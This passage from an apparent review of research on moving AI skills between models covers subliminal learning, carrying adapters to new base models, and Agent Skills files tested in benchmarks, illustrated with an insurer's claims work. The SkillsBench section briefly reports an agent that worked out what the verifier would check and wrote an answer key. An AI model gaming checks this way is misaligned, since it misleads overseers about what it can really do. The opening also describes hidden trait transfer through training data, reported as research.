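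In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) looked for the mechanism and found that instructing the teacher to love an animal shifts its activations in a nearly constant direction. Training a student on the teacher's numbers gives the student a similar shift. Different models use different directions for the same concept. Adding Qwen's direction to its activations made Qwen better at predicting the numbers that its animal-loving version had produced. Adding the corresponding direction in another model, OLMo, to OLMo's activations made OLMo worse at predicting Qwen's numbers.

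The most thorough test of mismatched bases is *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026). It used small models whose starting weights and training data the researchers could vary separately. For each kind of mismatch, the table shows the share of students that preferred the target animal more strongly than every control student did, and the typical size of the gain among those students.

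| How teacher and student differed | Students above every control | Median gain among these, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, training text in another order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, text in the same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different size | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

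A shared base is therefore not necessary, contrary to what the first experiments suggested, but without one the effect is usually only a small fraction as large. In one exception, a student gained 61 points from a teacher with different starting weights. The strongest transfers between different models tended to follow very long training, which damaged the students' general language ability.

Some apparent exceptions have a simpler explanation. In another of Tang and colleagues' set-ups, the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next word, and pairs from the same model had no consistent advantage. But those probabilities include the ones for animal names. In one version of the set-up, almost nothing passed from the smaller model to the larger once the names were removed from the training signal. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) recounts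 that biases can also pass between model families through ordinary prose. Feng and colleagues report that people and AI judges can often find traces of the bias in such prose. Any model can learn from meaningful words, whereas arbitrary numbers mostly affect a model built like the one that wrote them.

Researchers still disagree about when the effect occurs. Nief and colleagues concluded that it is a by-product of adapters and is weak at both very low and very high ranks. But Tang and colleagues produced it without adapters, and Feng and colleagues, who tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, found that it weakens steadily as rank rises. A fondness for wolves is also much simpler than knowing how to settle a claim, so the experiment is better evidence about how models store what they learn than about how to move skills. The practical risk for the insurer is that training one instance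 on the outputs of a similar instance may pass on habits that nobody could spot by reading the training data.

### Carrying an adapter to a new base model

When a developer replaces a base model, the owner of an adapter would like to keep using it with the new one. Chen and colleagues tested this on a task where a good general model can't simply guess the answer. They trained a personal adapter for each of 19 people to predict which of 15 tags that person would give a film. Each person had labelled between 92 and 251 films. Below is the average accuracy, in per cent, before and after three changes of base model.

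| What predicts the tags | Qwen3-4B to a retrained version of the same shape | Qwen3-4B to Qwen3.5-4B | Phi-3.5-mini to Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old base with personal adapter | 58.9 | 58.9 | 57.0 |
| New base with a general film-tagging adapter | 44.5 | 46.7 | 43.3 |
| New base with the old personal adapter | 51.6 | Doesn't fit | About 26.5, using the parts that fit |
| New base with a new adapter, trained on the old model's answers | 58.1 | 59.5 | 56.7 |
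| New base with a new adapter, trained on the person's own tags | 58.3 | 61.2 | 57.2 |

The whole adapter could be copied only to the retrained version of Qwen3-4B, where it kept about half of what personal training had added over the general adapter (7.1 of 14.4 points). Accuracy fell for 18 of the 19 people. Qwen3.5-4B has fewer layers than Qwen3-4B, a different kind of attention in most of them and a vocabulary 63% larger, so many parts of the old adapter don't fit it. Some of the old matrices fit Phi-4-mini, but they raised accuracy by only 0.3 points over the base with no adapter. Chen and colleagues also tried a published method for converting adapters between models. The converted adapter scored 8.9%, far below the 26.3% of the new base alone and not much better than choosing among the 15 tags at random. They wrote their own version of the method because the released code didn't support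 these two models, so another implementation might do better.

Smaller changes to the base model do less harm to an adapter, though how much harm is hard to predict. In *ReLoRA*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) continued training Llama 3.1 8B on biomedical papers, then on product reviews, computer science papers and news. An adapter trained on the original model did worse on every updated version, but each version still did better with the adapter than without it. Of the updated versions, the adapter did best on the last, even though that one had been trained the longest, possibly because news resembles the text that Llama first learned from. The number of updates is evidently a poor guide to how useful an adapter will remain.

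The weight given to the old adapter also matters. In another test by Xu and colleagues, on a collection of newsgroup posts, adding the old adapter to the base model's own change gave 35.6% accuracy. Almost doubling the adapter's weight and reducing the weight of the base model's change raised accuracy to 77.2%. Their full method starts from the best mixture and retrains the adapter, at first keeping it close to that mixture and later letting it move freely. It restored the required quality up to 8.9 times as fast as the alternatives they tested.

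Starting from an old adapter can also help when training one for a somewhat different model. Dinh and colleagues moved adapters from Qwen2.5, which handles text, to Qwen2.5-VL, a model built on it that also handles images. They ran the same text through both models, recorded the activations, and used regression to find a matrix *T* that converts the new model's activations into approximately the old model's. Replacing *A* with *AT*ᵀ then gives the adapter roughly the inputs it was trained on. After further training on each of ten new text tasks, usually with 1,200 to 3,000 examples, the moved adapters averaged 83.3% accuracy, against 82.2% for adapters trained from scratch on the same examples, so most of the skill evidently came from the new examples. In one set of runs, old adapters reached 83.0% without the conversion and 83.7% with it, a difference of less than a point. The method also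 requires that the two models share a vocabulary and that their layers correspond one to one, so it doesn't work between a Llama model and a Qwen model.

Other researchers try to avoid retraining. *Cross-LoRA* (2025) converts the adapter without any data by aligning the main directions in the two language models' weight matrices, but its gains over a model with no adapter were small. *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning in Diffusion Models* (2025) does something similar for image generators, and works on updated or slimmed-down versions of one model because their layers remain strongly correlated.

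For full task vectors, *Cross-Model Transfer of Task Vectors via Few-Shot Orthogonal Alignment* (2025) estimates a rotation between two image models from a few examples, which is a looser version of finding the matrix *P* above. *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training* (2026) extends the idea to models of different widths by trying to reproduce the vector's effect on activations. *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer* (2026) also handles different widths but assumes the same general architecture. *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models* (2025) uses a small set of labelled examples to estimate whether each weight in the new model should go up or down, then discards the parts of the old vector that would move a weight the other way.

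These methods show that models trained on different data share enough structure for some of a skill to survive conversion. But much of the evidence comes from image models, and nobody has yet shown that an office skill can be moved between two unrelated language models without new training.

The most reliable method in Chen and colleagues' experiments trains a new adapter instead of moving the old weights. The old model, with its adapter, predicts tags for stored film descriptions, and the new adapter learns to reproduce those predictions. This is a form of distillation, which works between any two models that handle the same task. It preserved the old accuracy almost completely in all three cases, and one such migration on a phone took 38 minutes and used a fifth of the battery. However, it carries over more of the old model's mistakes than retraining on the person's own tags does, and the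 old base must remain available until the predictions are done.

### Similar instances, and a stock of ageing adapters

For skills held in weights, two instances are similar only if they run on the same version of the same base model. Sharing a brand or even an identical architecture isn't enough, as the retrained Qwen3-4B shows. If the Leeds and Bristol instances run on the same version, Bristol can attach the Leeds adapter and have the whole skill within seconds. If Bristol's base model is one update ahead, Bristol may get half the benefit. If its base model is from another family, Bristol will probably need to train its own adapter.

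The condition also makes adapters short-lived. Apple's documentation ties each adapter to one version of the model on its phones, and Chen and colleagues count at least three changes to that model between mid-2025 and June 2026. In *ReLoRA*, Xu and colleagues consider a firm with 2,000 adapters that each take four hours to train on one high-end chip. Retraining them all for a new base model would take 8,000 chip-hours.

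At an assumed £2 per chip-hour, that comes to £8 per adapter. The examples are usually worth far more. If staff spent two minutes labelling each of 3,000 claims, the labels took 100 hours and cost perhaps £2,000. An owner who keeps the labelled examples can retrain cheaply for each new base model, while one who keeps only the adapter depends on access to the old model. However, privacy rules can require the insurer to delete the claims it would need for retraining.

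Testing the retrained model adds to the cost, and a good average can hide new mistakes. When Chen and colleagues retrained adapters for Qwen3.5-4B on people's own tags, accuracy rose by 2.3 points, yet the new models got 15% of the previously correct answers wrong. Because a retrained successor to the insurer's old instance makes different mistakes, the managers' checks on that instance are weaker evidence about the successor than about a copy. The successor needs its own checks before it settles claims alone.

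The insurer could avoid all this by staying on the old base. With an open-weight model it can do so indefinitely, though it would miss every general improvement. A firm that rents a closed model can stay only until the provider withdraws that version. Whether staying is worthwhile depends on what the adapter contains. A newer base may well read invoices better than the old one did with an invoice adapter, in which case the insurer can discard that adapter. But general improvements won't include knowledge of which contractors the Leeds office trusts, so the insurer has to transfer that knowledge itself each time it changes base.

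## Skills written down as files, and how well they work in other models

A skill file is easier to move to a new base model than an adapter is, because written instructions don't depend on the layout of a model's weights. The insurer can give the same page about water damage to any model that reads English. The new model may still do the job worse with the file than the old one did, and several research groups measured this in 2026.

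### How an agent loads a skill file

In the Agent Skills format, every skill folder must contain a text file called SKILL.md. The file starts with a few labelled lines that give the skill's name and a short description, followed by the instructions. The folder can also contain scripts and reference material.

According to Anthropic, an agent reads a skill's files in stages. It starts with only the name and description of each installed skill in its system prompt. When a task seems to match a description, the agent opens that skill's SKILL.md, which brings the full instructions into its context. If they refer to another document in the folder, the agent opens it only if the task requires it. The agent can also run a script without reading the code. Anthropic's PDF skill, for example, keeps the instructions for filling in forms in a separate document and includes a script that lists a form's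 fields without loading the PDF into the context.

A skill file for the insurer's water-damage claims might look like this:

```
---
name: water-damage-claims
description: Settles household claims for burst pipes, leaks and
  other water damage inside a home. Not for river or coastal floods.
---

# Water-damage claims

1. Find the source of the water. Our policies cover a leak from a
   neighbour's flat.
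2. Run scripts/compare_quotes.py on the repair quote. If the quote is
   more than 20% above local prices, ask for a second one.
3. If the claim is above £5,000, book a surveyor. Skip this step if a
   contractor in references/contractors.md did the repair.
4. Before paying, check that the invoice, the claim form and the
   policy all give the same address.
5. If no rule here fits the claim, pass it to a manager.
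```

The folder would also contain the list of contractors and the script that compares quotes, but not the record of claim 412, the managers' preferences for summaries or the payment login.

Suppose the insurer has thirty such folders, each with a description of 50 tokens and instructions of 2,000. An agent would start work with the 1,500 tokens of descriptions instead of all 61,500 tokens, and would add 2,000 each time it opened a file. The descriptions need to be good, because the agent sees nothing else when it decides whether to open a file. If the description above didn't mention leaks, an agent might settle a claim for a leaking boiler without reading the rules.

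### From Anthropic's format to a shared standard

Anthropic launched Agent Skills in October 2025. According to Anthropic's *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026), developers published thousands of skills within weeks and wrote software that let other agents, including OpenAI's Codex, load them. On 18 December 2025 Anthropic published the format as an open standard, which any company can build into its products. The aim, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic publishes Agent Skills as an open standard for AI platforms*, is for skills that work in Claude to work just as well in other AI systems.

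Rivals adopted the format quickly. In *Agent Skills*, the developer Simon Willison (2025) listed Cursor, GitHub and VS Code among the early adopters. He noted that OpenAI was missing, but added a day later that it had put skills into its Codex documentation. Willison also guessed that the standard would end up with the Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation body that Anthropic founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block.

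On 22 October 2026, Anthropic handed over the format's name, logo, code repositories and web domain, and the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced Agent Skills as one of four new projects. Engineers from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and other companies now maintain the format as individuals. By Anthropic's count, more than 70 agent platforms, including ChatGPT, had adopted it by the handover, and people had published 1 million skills and installed them nearly 280 million times. These figures show that the format is popular, but they don't measure whether the installed skills help anyone.

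The standard is also loose. Willison called it "deliciously tiny" and heavily under-specified. For instance, one optional line lists the tools a skill may use, but according to the specification, some agents may not support it. KIberblick's *Agent Skills wechseln zur Linux Foundation* (2026) notes that the specification had no version number when it changed hands, though Anthropic has proposed numbered releases. Any of the 70 platforms should be able to open the insurer's file, but an agent that can't run scripts would get stuck at step 2. The harness can therefore change how useful a file is even when the model stays the same, as results from the benchmark SkillsBench also show.

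Once another agent can open the file, how useful it is depends on what else has changed. The insurer might give it to a new model that handles the same claims. It might use the file for theft claims, which is transfer to another task. Or it might sell the file to another insurer whose water-damage claims are similar but fall under different rules, which is transfer to another workplace. A sale could involve all three changes at once, but researchers have mostly tested them separately, and the results differ considerably.

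### Using the file with another model

In *EvoMoSkill*, Feng, Tang and colleagues (2026) built a separate library of skill files for each of several models, without changing the models' weights. After a model attempted a set of practice tasks, a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, compared the failed attempts with successful ones and wrote or edited the files. The system kept an edit only if it passed repeated comparisons with the old version and a check on other tasks. Each finished library had one file of general advice, several specialist files and a router that chose at most one specialist file for each task.

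The researchers then gave each library, unchanged, to two models it wasn't built for. The tests were household tasks in a text simulation called ALFWorld, questions with search results attached, and edits to real spreadsheets. The table gives scores in per cent.

| Test | Model doing the work | No skill files | With the other two models' libraries | With its own library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks | Qwen3.5-4B | 32.1 | 64.9 and 82.1 | 88.1 |
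| Household tasks | Qwen3-32B | 40.3 | 76.9 and 80.6 | 86.6 |
| Household tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.6 | 87.3 and 91.0 | 95.5 |
| Questions | Qwen3.5-4B | 68.2 | 72.4 and 77.4 | 81.1 |
| Questions | Qwen3-32B | 72.3 | 75.1 and 78.1 | 81.0 |
| Questions | Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.8 | 86.9 and 87.4 | 88.1 |
| Spreadsheets | Qwen3.5-4B | 9.6 | 23.6 and 27.5 | 28.9 |
| Spreadsheets | Qwen3-32B | 22.5 | 36.4 and 39.3 | 42.9 |
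| Spreadsheets | Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.8 | 69.3 and 74.3 | 80.7 |

All 18 borrowed libraries improved a model's results compared with having no skill files, by 2.9 to 50 percentage points, but none helped as much as the library built for that model. A borrowed library typically gave about 70% of the improvement that the model's own library gave, with a range from a third to 93%.

A library built for a stronger model didn't always work better when another model used it. The smallest model, Qwen3.5-4B, did better in all three tests with Qwen3-32B's library than with Claude's. This is probably because Claude made fewer simple mistakes, so its library contained fewer warnings about them.

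GPT-5.6 Sol wrote all the libraries, which differed in whose failures it had studied. The experiment is therefore good evidence that several models can follow one capable writer's instructions, but weaker evidence that an ordinary instance could write up its own experience for others. Capable writing also wasn't enough by itself. When GPT-5.6 Sol wrote one file per test from a description and some examples, without revising it, scores rose in 9 of 25 comparisons, fell in 11 and stayed the same in 5.

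The choice of file also matters. Loading every specialist file at once lowered the score in eight of nine comparisons and left it unchanged in the ninth. With specialist files chosen at random, Qwen3.5-4B answered 67.0% of the questions correctly, slightly fewer than with no skill files.

Belikova, Parchiev and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents*, tested more models on tasks closer to office work. Their benchmark, AFTER, has 382 tasks from six technology-sector jobs, such as project manager and data scientist, and 22 skill files in the Agent Skills format. They gave 13 models the same files without adjusting them for any model. A set of files drafted by an AI model raised the share of tasks completed without error by 0.9 to 5.3 percentage points for 12 of the 13 models. A set that people had adapted from public sources made almost no difference on average. In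 this part of the study, the models had no tools and only one attempt at each task, so an agent that could run a skill's scripts might gain more.

In the same study, files revised using logs from several models reached 73.1% accuracy when tested across models, while files revised using one model's logs reached between 36.0% and 59.4%. Pooling logs probably helps because a quirk of one model seldom appears in the others' logs, so the reviser is less likely to mistake it for a feature of the job. Logs from weaker models also produced more transferable files than logs from stronger ones, which is consistent with Qwen3.5-4B's trouble with Claude's library. An insurer that expects to change models could run a few claims through several models before writing the file.

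A skill file can also include code that does part of the work. *SKILL-DISCO* (Guo, Qi and colleagues, 2026) started from GPT-4o's successful runs on ALFWorld tasks. It rewrote each run as a program and split it into pieces, such as "search the room until you find the object, then take it". It grouped similar pieces and wrote one Python function for each common pattern. It then discarded the functions that failed on further tasks, leaving five.

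Other models could call these functions without any changes. Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model than the leading ones, completed 73 of 134 new household tasks by itself and 132 with the functions GPT-4o had written. That was slightly more than the 129 GPT-4o completed without the functions, and one fewer than the 133 it completed with them.

The improvement was so large because one function call could replace as many as 33 separate actions, and the model only had to choose the right function and name the object. On realistic websites, where the model had to do more itself, the same method raised the other five models' success rates by between 0 and 8.6 points, and Qwen3.5-9B went from 21.2% to 23.9%. Guo and colleagues don't expect the method to help with reading comprehension or writing. In the insurer's file, the script that compares quotes should work equally well for any model that can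 run it, but deciding whether a claimant's story is plausible would still depend on the model.

The evidence for this kind of transfer is fairly strong, since several groups tested dozens of pairings and got results in the same direction. But it comes mostly from tasks that a program can score, and from models that were no longer the best available by late 2026. It also doesn't show that an insurer can change models without testing, because a file that keeps 70% of its benefit on average may lose the part that mattered for a particular office.

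### Using the file for another task

Reusing a skill for a different task is less reliable. Feng, Bijoy and colleagues (2026), in *Break It Down, Pass It On*, had agents work through a series of tasks, write down what they learned and retrieve the most relevant entries for later tasks. They tested 11 models on three benchmarks covering apps such as email, office documents and data analysis.

In the experiment, an agent wrote either one entry for a whole task or one for each subtask, and stored each entry as either text or a Python function. The results below are average success rates, in per cent.

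| How the agent worked and recorded experience | No stored skills | Text | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole tasks | 22.1 | 20.9 | 18.0 |
| Subtasks | 24.8 | 26.7 | 25.3 |

Agents that stored lessons from whole tasks did worse than agents that stored nothing. Suppose the insurer's instance records how it settled a burst pipe claim with two quotes and a trusted contractor. Most of that record is irrelevant to a stolen bicycle claim, but it might still distract the agent or lead it to book an unnecessary surveyor. A separate note on checking quotes would help with water, fire and some theft claims.

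The subtask agents also planned their work differently, so the researchers checked whether that explained the result. They gave the subtask notes to the agents that worked on whole tasks. Those agents did better on all three benchmarks than they had with their own notes, so the notes themselves evidently made a difference. The average gain from subtask notes was still small, at 1.9 points for text and 0.5 for code, each with an uncertainty of about 2 points either way. Results also varied widely between models. On the app tasks, storing whole-task functions reduced GPT-OSS-120B's success from 27.3% to 1.0%, while subtask functions raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 68.3% to 77.5%, more than text did.

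*Break It Down, Pass It On* and SKILL-DISCO made their functions differently, which may explain why their results seem to conflict, with code doing worse than text on average in the first. In *Break It Down, Pass It On*, an agent wrote each function from one run, successful or not, and the system removed only duplicates and functions that wouldn't load. SKILL-DISCO combined many successful runs and tested the resulting functions. Without the combining step, SKILL-DISCO produced 43 overlapping functions instead of five, and GPT-4o's success rate on household tasks fell to 53.0%, compared with 96.3% with no functions. A function made from a single case can be worse than none because an agent that calls it repeats the details of that case exactly, whereas an agent can ignore part of a text note.

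To predict which notes will transfer, the researchers behind *Break It Down, Pass It On* proposed a score that needs only the notes and the descriptions of the tasks. A program measures the similarity in meaning, *c*ⱼ, between a note and each of *N* tasks. The note's specificity is the share of pairs of tasks that are no more similar to each other than the note is to its closest task. Its abstractness reflects how evenly its relevance is spread:

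abstractness = e^*H* / *N*, where *H* = −Σ *p*ⱼ ln *p*ⱼ

and each *p*ⱼ is proportional to e^(10*c*ⱼ), with all of them adding up to 1. A note that is equally relevant to every task has an abstractness of 1, and a note that is relevant to only one task has an abstractness close to 1/*N*. The utility score is specificity times abstractness.

Here is how three notes might score on 100 claims. The similarities and specificities are made up, and the specificities depend on how much the claims resemble one another.

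| Note | Similarity to the claims | Specificity | Abstractness | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened in claim 412 | 0.9 to one claim, 0.2 to 99 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| How to check a plumber's quote | 0.6 to 40 claims, 0.2 to 60 | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| "Work carefully" | 0.1 to all 100 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.05 |

In the experiment, subtask agents succeeded at 22.8% of tasks when they retrieved the lowest-scoring notes and 31.0% when they retrieved the highest-scoring ones. Easier tasks could explain some of that gap, but when the researchers split a library in half by score and ran the same tasks with each half, agents did better with the higher-scoring half. An insurer could use the score as a quick first check, though it measures only relevance, so a note that reversed the surveyor rule would score about as well as the correct one.

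Practice on too few tasks can also make skill files work worse on new ones. Belikova and colleagues tested five systems that revise skill files automatically, using tasks with PDFs, spreadsheets and slides. One system, EvoSkill, from Alzubi and colleagues, looks for the causes of failures, proposes changes to the files and keeps the versions that do better. After practice on a single task, EvoSkill raised the share of checks passed on practice work by 14.9 points but lowered it on new tasks by 2.7. After practice on five tasks, EvoSkill still lowered the share passed on new tasks, by 3.9 points, while another system, Hermes, raised it by 18.0.

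EvoSkill did much better in the *EvoMoSkill* experiments, where it raised the average scores of all five models tested by 4.8 to 12.3 points. In those experiments, it had 51 to 400 practice tasks for each benchmark. The number of practice tasks is a likely reason for the different results, although the tasks and models also differed.

Skills can transfer between tasks that share most of their steps. *EvoMoSkill* also tested models on a type of household task that had been left out of practice entirely, such as tasks that involve two objects. Each model solved at most three fewer of the 17 or 18 test tasks than when practice had included that type. But all the tasks used the same simulated homes and the same few actions. Moving a skill from water damage claims to theft claims would change more of the task than this test did, and moving it from claims to sales would change nearly all of it.

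Results for transferring skills between tasks are mixed, and how a skill is written matters more than it does for transfer between models. A benefit is most plausible when the skill is a tested procedure that the new task also needs.

### Using the file in another workplace

A skill can fail to transfer even when the task has the same name. Belikova and colleagues revised a skill file for PDFs using either project managers' tasks or data scientists' tasks. Each version improved performance in the job it came from, by 11.7 points for project managers and 6.2 for data scientists. When they swapped the versions, performance fell by 4.8 to 7.5 points. A project manager may want a summary for executives, while a data scientist wants every row of a table, so advice to keep only the main figures helps the project manager but harms the data scientist.

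This is the most limited evidence of the three. The result concerns one skill and two jobs, both simulated within a benchmark about technology companies, and none of these experiments moved a file between two real firms. The swap also changed what people wanted from the task, so it overlaps with transfer to another task. Still, there is good reason to expect similar failures elsewhere. Angie Jones points out in *Agent Skills*, an article for the Agentic AI Foundation, that an agent may know how to do a task without knowing a team's process or what the team considers a good result. A skill file supplies that information, so much of what makes it useful in one workplace can cause errors in another.

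A new model that misunderstands the insurer's file will probably make some obviously bad decisions. A rival insurer that buys the file could have a worse problem, because its agent might follow the file perfectly and still be wrong. If the rival's policies exclude leaks from a neighbour's flat, step 1 would make the agent pay claims it should refuse. The first insurer's tests wouldn't catch this, because the payments are correct under the first insurer's rules. The rival needs test cases from its own claims, with answers that its own staff have checked.

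Some lines of the example file would transfer better than others. With a new model, all five steps still apply, although the insurer may have to reword some of them. A more cautious model, for example, might read step 5 as a reason to send half its claims to a manager. For theft claims, the address check and perhaps the comparison of quotes are worth keeping. Another insurer could also use those two steps if the script has prices for its region, but it would need its own surveyor threshold, list of contractors and rule about neighbours' leaks.

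The insurer can prepare for this by dividing the folder. It could put the quote check in its own skill file, which agents could use for any kind of damage, and keep the £5,000 threshold and the contractors in a short document of local settings. The Leeds and Bristol offices could then share everything except the settings, and a buyer would know which pages to replace.

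## Whether packaging a skill is automatic or takes labour

The insurer's skill file for water damage is short, but somebody had to work out from 1,000 claims which rules belonged in it. People disagree about how hard that is. Some think packaging is a by-product of doing the job, because the agent's log already records every step and a program can cheaply turn it into a skill file overnight. Others think packaging is skilled work, because someone has to notice what made the job go well, decide how widely it applies and test the result. Experiments from 2026 support each view under different conditions.

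### Knowledge that nobody has written down

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi gave the classic reason to expect packaging to be hard. People can pick out a friend's face in a crowd without being able to explain how. Polanyi called this kind of knowledge tacit, and wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". Even a correct description may be useless to a learner. Polanyi worked out that cyclists stay upright by steering a curve that gets gentler with the square of their speed, and pointed out that nobody learns to ride from this rule.

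Patel applies the idea to AI in Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (2026). He imagines a student who has never touched a saxophone trying to play one, doing badly and leaving notes about what went wrong. The next student reads the notes, also plays badly and adds more. Patel doubts that any amount of text would let a later student play well on the first try, and expects the same problem with many workplace skills if AIs "just write markdown files from session to session".

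The comparison fits AI only in part. A saxophonist's lips and fingers change with practice, whereas what an instance learns on the job normally stays in its context and its files. A second instance with the same full log would have everything the first one learned. Some of this is lost when someone shortens the log, as in the tests by Asawa and colleagues, where an agent gained more from its full history than from its own notepad.

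Patel's example is stronger as a warning about what the base model lacks. A page of notes probably won't teach a model to tell a burst-pipe stain from rising damp in a photograph. If the model can already see the difference, one sentence is enough to tell it that the insurer treats the two differently.

### Files written by people and by agents

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested written skills by giving agents 87 tasks from eight fields, including finance, office work and natural science. The researchers estimate that all but six of the tasks would take a human specialist at least an hour. Each task comes with skill files selected or written by people, and with a verifier, here a program that checks the finished work and returns a pass or a fail. The researchers ran every task three times with the files and three times without, in 18 combinations of model and harness.

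The files raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. All 18 combinations improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 percentage points. The gain also depended on the harness. With the files, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 60.8% of tasks in Google's own harness and 52.8% in the open-source OpenHands, although its scores without the files were only about two points apart.

The gains were largest where the job depends on a convention that models don't think to use. In one task, agents had to identify which river stations were at risk of flooding. Without a skill file, they improvised their own statistics and passed 1.9% of the time. With a file that specified which probability distribution the US Geological Survey uses and how to call the function that fits it, they passed 68.5% of the time. Natural science tasks gained 28.8 points on average, while software engineering gained 11.6 and mathematics 9.7,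 probably because models learn more about those two in training.

Tasks with files of standard length gained 21.5 points, but the five tasks with the longest files gained only 0.7. Agents did worse with the files on 13 tasks, and Li and colleagues often traced this to a file that prescribed a heavier method than the task needed. Writing a good file therefore seems to require knowing what to leave out.

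For three of the combinations, Li and colleagues also tested skill files that agents wrote for themselves. An agent read the task, looked around its working folder and wrote the files with Anthropic's official skill-writing tool. It was told not to solve the task. A fresh agent then attempted the task with those files. The table gives pass rates in per cent.

| Model and harness | No skill files | Files written by an agent | Files from people |
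|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 43.0 | 34.9 | 61.2 |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 46.8 | 35.5 | 66.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI | 36.0 | 24.5 | 60.8 |

To explain the drop, Li and colleagues read a small number of logs closely. In ten of twelve runs with Codex and Gemini CLI, the second agent never opened or mentioned the files. In Claude Code, where both agents shared one session, writing the files sometimes left no room for the task. When agents did use the files, they trusted the mistakes in them. One file gave the measurements of a 3D scan as millimetres, and the agent reported a mass that was wrong by a factor of a thousand. The researchers later changed the verifier to accept the millimetre reading too, so the mistake was more forgivable than it looks. The clearest success was also weak evidence that a skill had been packaged, because the first agent had worked out what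 the verifier would check and written down an answer key.

This doesn't fully explain the drop. An unopened file shouldn't change the score, yet Codex lost 11.3 points. The researchers picked logs with extreme differences, which may not be typical. In an earlier version of the benchmark, agents scored only 1.3 points lower with agent-written files than with no files, so the size of the deficit seems to depend heavily on the set-up. It is safer to conclude only that writing instructions in advance didn't help the agents.

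That earlier figure comes from *SkillsBench Review*, a critique of the benchmark when it had 84 tasks. The reviewers complain that the skill files fit their tasks too well. Li and colleagues require contributors to draw on expertise that exists independently of the benchmark, but every skill file that the reviewers examined came from the person who had written the task. One file was for comparing hedge fund filings from the same two quarters that the task asked about. In a real office, an agent would have to find a file that someone wrote for a similar job, and there might not be one.

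The reviewers also object to the choice of tasks. The version they reviewed had two healthcare tasks and no legal ones. Contributors earned co-authorship of the paper, which attracts academics more than practising nurses or lawyers. Every task also needed an answer that a program can check, which would have ruled out judging whether a non-compete clause is enforceable.

The current paper contains two more reasons to treat 16.6 points as a high estimate. Li and colleagues took their skill files from the top quarter by quality, which averaged 10.1 out of 12, compared with 6.2 for public skills in general. They also rejected tasks on which the files made no measurable difference, which almost inevitably raises the average gain. The benchmark therefore measures how much good files help on tasks where files make a measurable difference.

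Bek, Bok and Sun (*FinSkillBench*, August 2026) found a similar pattern in investment management. They tested nine models on 12 kinds of task, such as choosing a portfolio or estimating losses in a market crash. Excluding one model that failed everything, the average score rose from 0.366 without files to 0.528 with packages made by people, but only to 0.371 with files that agents wrote themselves. The agents had to write those files mid-task, within the same 12-turn limit, and could not test them. They used about twice as many tokens as agents with no files.

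The packages contained tested programs as well as instructions, so some of the labour in packaging is evidently ordinary programming. Agents without the packages also lacked the finance tools, so the 0.162 gain combines the effects of advice and software. The score on portfolio choice without constraints rose from 0.247 to 0.719. In trials, models had usually known what calculation to do but had corrupted large tables of numbers when they copied them out, and a script avoids the copying. The packages made no difference to extracting figures from company accounts, which the models could already do fairly well.

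### Skills built from the web

*SkillAlchemy* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), also from August, challenged the inference that packaging needs people because people's files work and agents' files don't. It used SkillsBench's own 87 tasks. Its program receives a short description of a job and searches documentation, code repositories and other sources for how to do it.

The program mainly determines how far each finding applies. It looks for cases that differ in one respect, such as planning a holiday for a family and for a solo traveller. If the sources treat the two differently, the program records a condition. It turns a procedure into a general instruction only if the procedure applies broadly according to a source, or if sources agree across different cases. It includes a procedure with narrower support in the skill file as an example, and leaves out any with weak or conflicting support.

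Wang and colleagues tested the finished files with four combinations of model and harness, which gave 1,740 runs for each kind of file.

| Source of the skill files | Pass rate, % |
|---|---|
| No skill files | 35.9 |
| Anthropic's skill-writing tool, with web access | 40.6 |
| OpenAI's skill-writing tool, with web access | 42.2 |
| MUSE-Autoskill, which learns from attempts at tasks | 47.2 |
| People | 54.4 |
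| SkillAlchemy | 55.8 |

SkillAlchemy's lead over people is too small to mean much, but even a tie is striking for a program that takes about 23 minutes per task. When the researchers cut the two official tools off from the web, agents given files from those tools scored 1.4 points lower than agents with no files. When the tools had web access, agents given their files scored 5.5 points higher than agents with no files. The information available to the writer therefore matters a great deal, whether the writer is a person or a program.

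Any test of this kind may be weakened because SkillsBench's files are public, and a program that searches the web could find them unless the experimenters block them. SkillAlchemy lets its user exclude sources, and the result depends on how well the exclusion worked.

Even if the result holds up, packaging still depends on human labour, because SkillAlchemy reuses documentation and issue reports that people wrote. Some knowledge, such as which contractors the Leeds office trusts, isn't on any website. The program also did clearly worse than people on media tasks, where its files described the overall procedure but often missed the exact steps and settings needed where the work tends to go wrong. People tend to learn these details by doing the job, which makes them the closest thing in the experiment to Polanyi's tacit knowledge.

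### Skills compiled from checked work

The best case for packaging as a by-product comes from *Learning by Doing* (Chalef, Evans and colleagues, November 2026), which describes software that writes skill files from logs of agents at work. Chalef, Evans and their colleagues work for Zep, which sells the software.

In the main tests, a strong model, Claude Opus 5.5, attempted tasks from three benchmarks, and each benchmark's verifier marked the attempts. Zep's software then compiled skill files from the successful attempts, with no human editing. Three cheaper models (GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) attempted the tasks with and without the files, at different levels of reasoning effort. Pass rates are in per cent and gains in percentage points.

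| Benchmark | Cheaper models without skills | Gain from skills | Opus 5.5 without skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service at a simulated bank | 13.1 to 46.4 | 5.2 to 15.5 | 57.2 |
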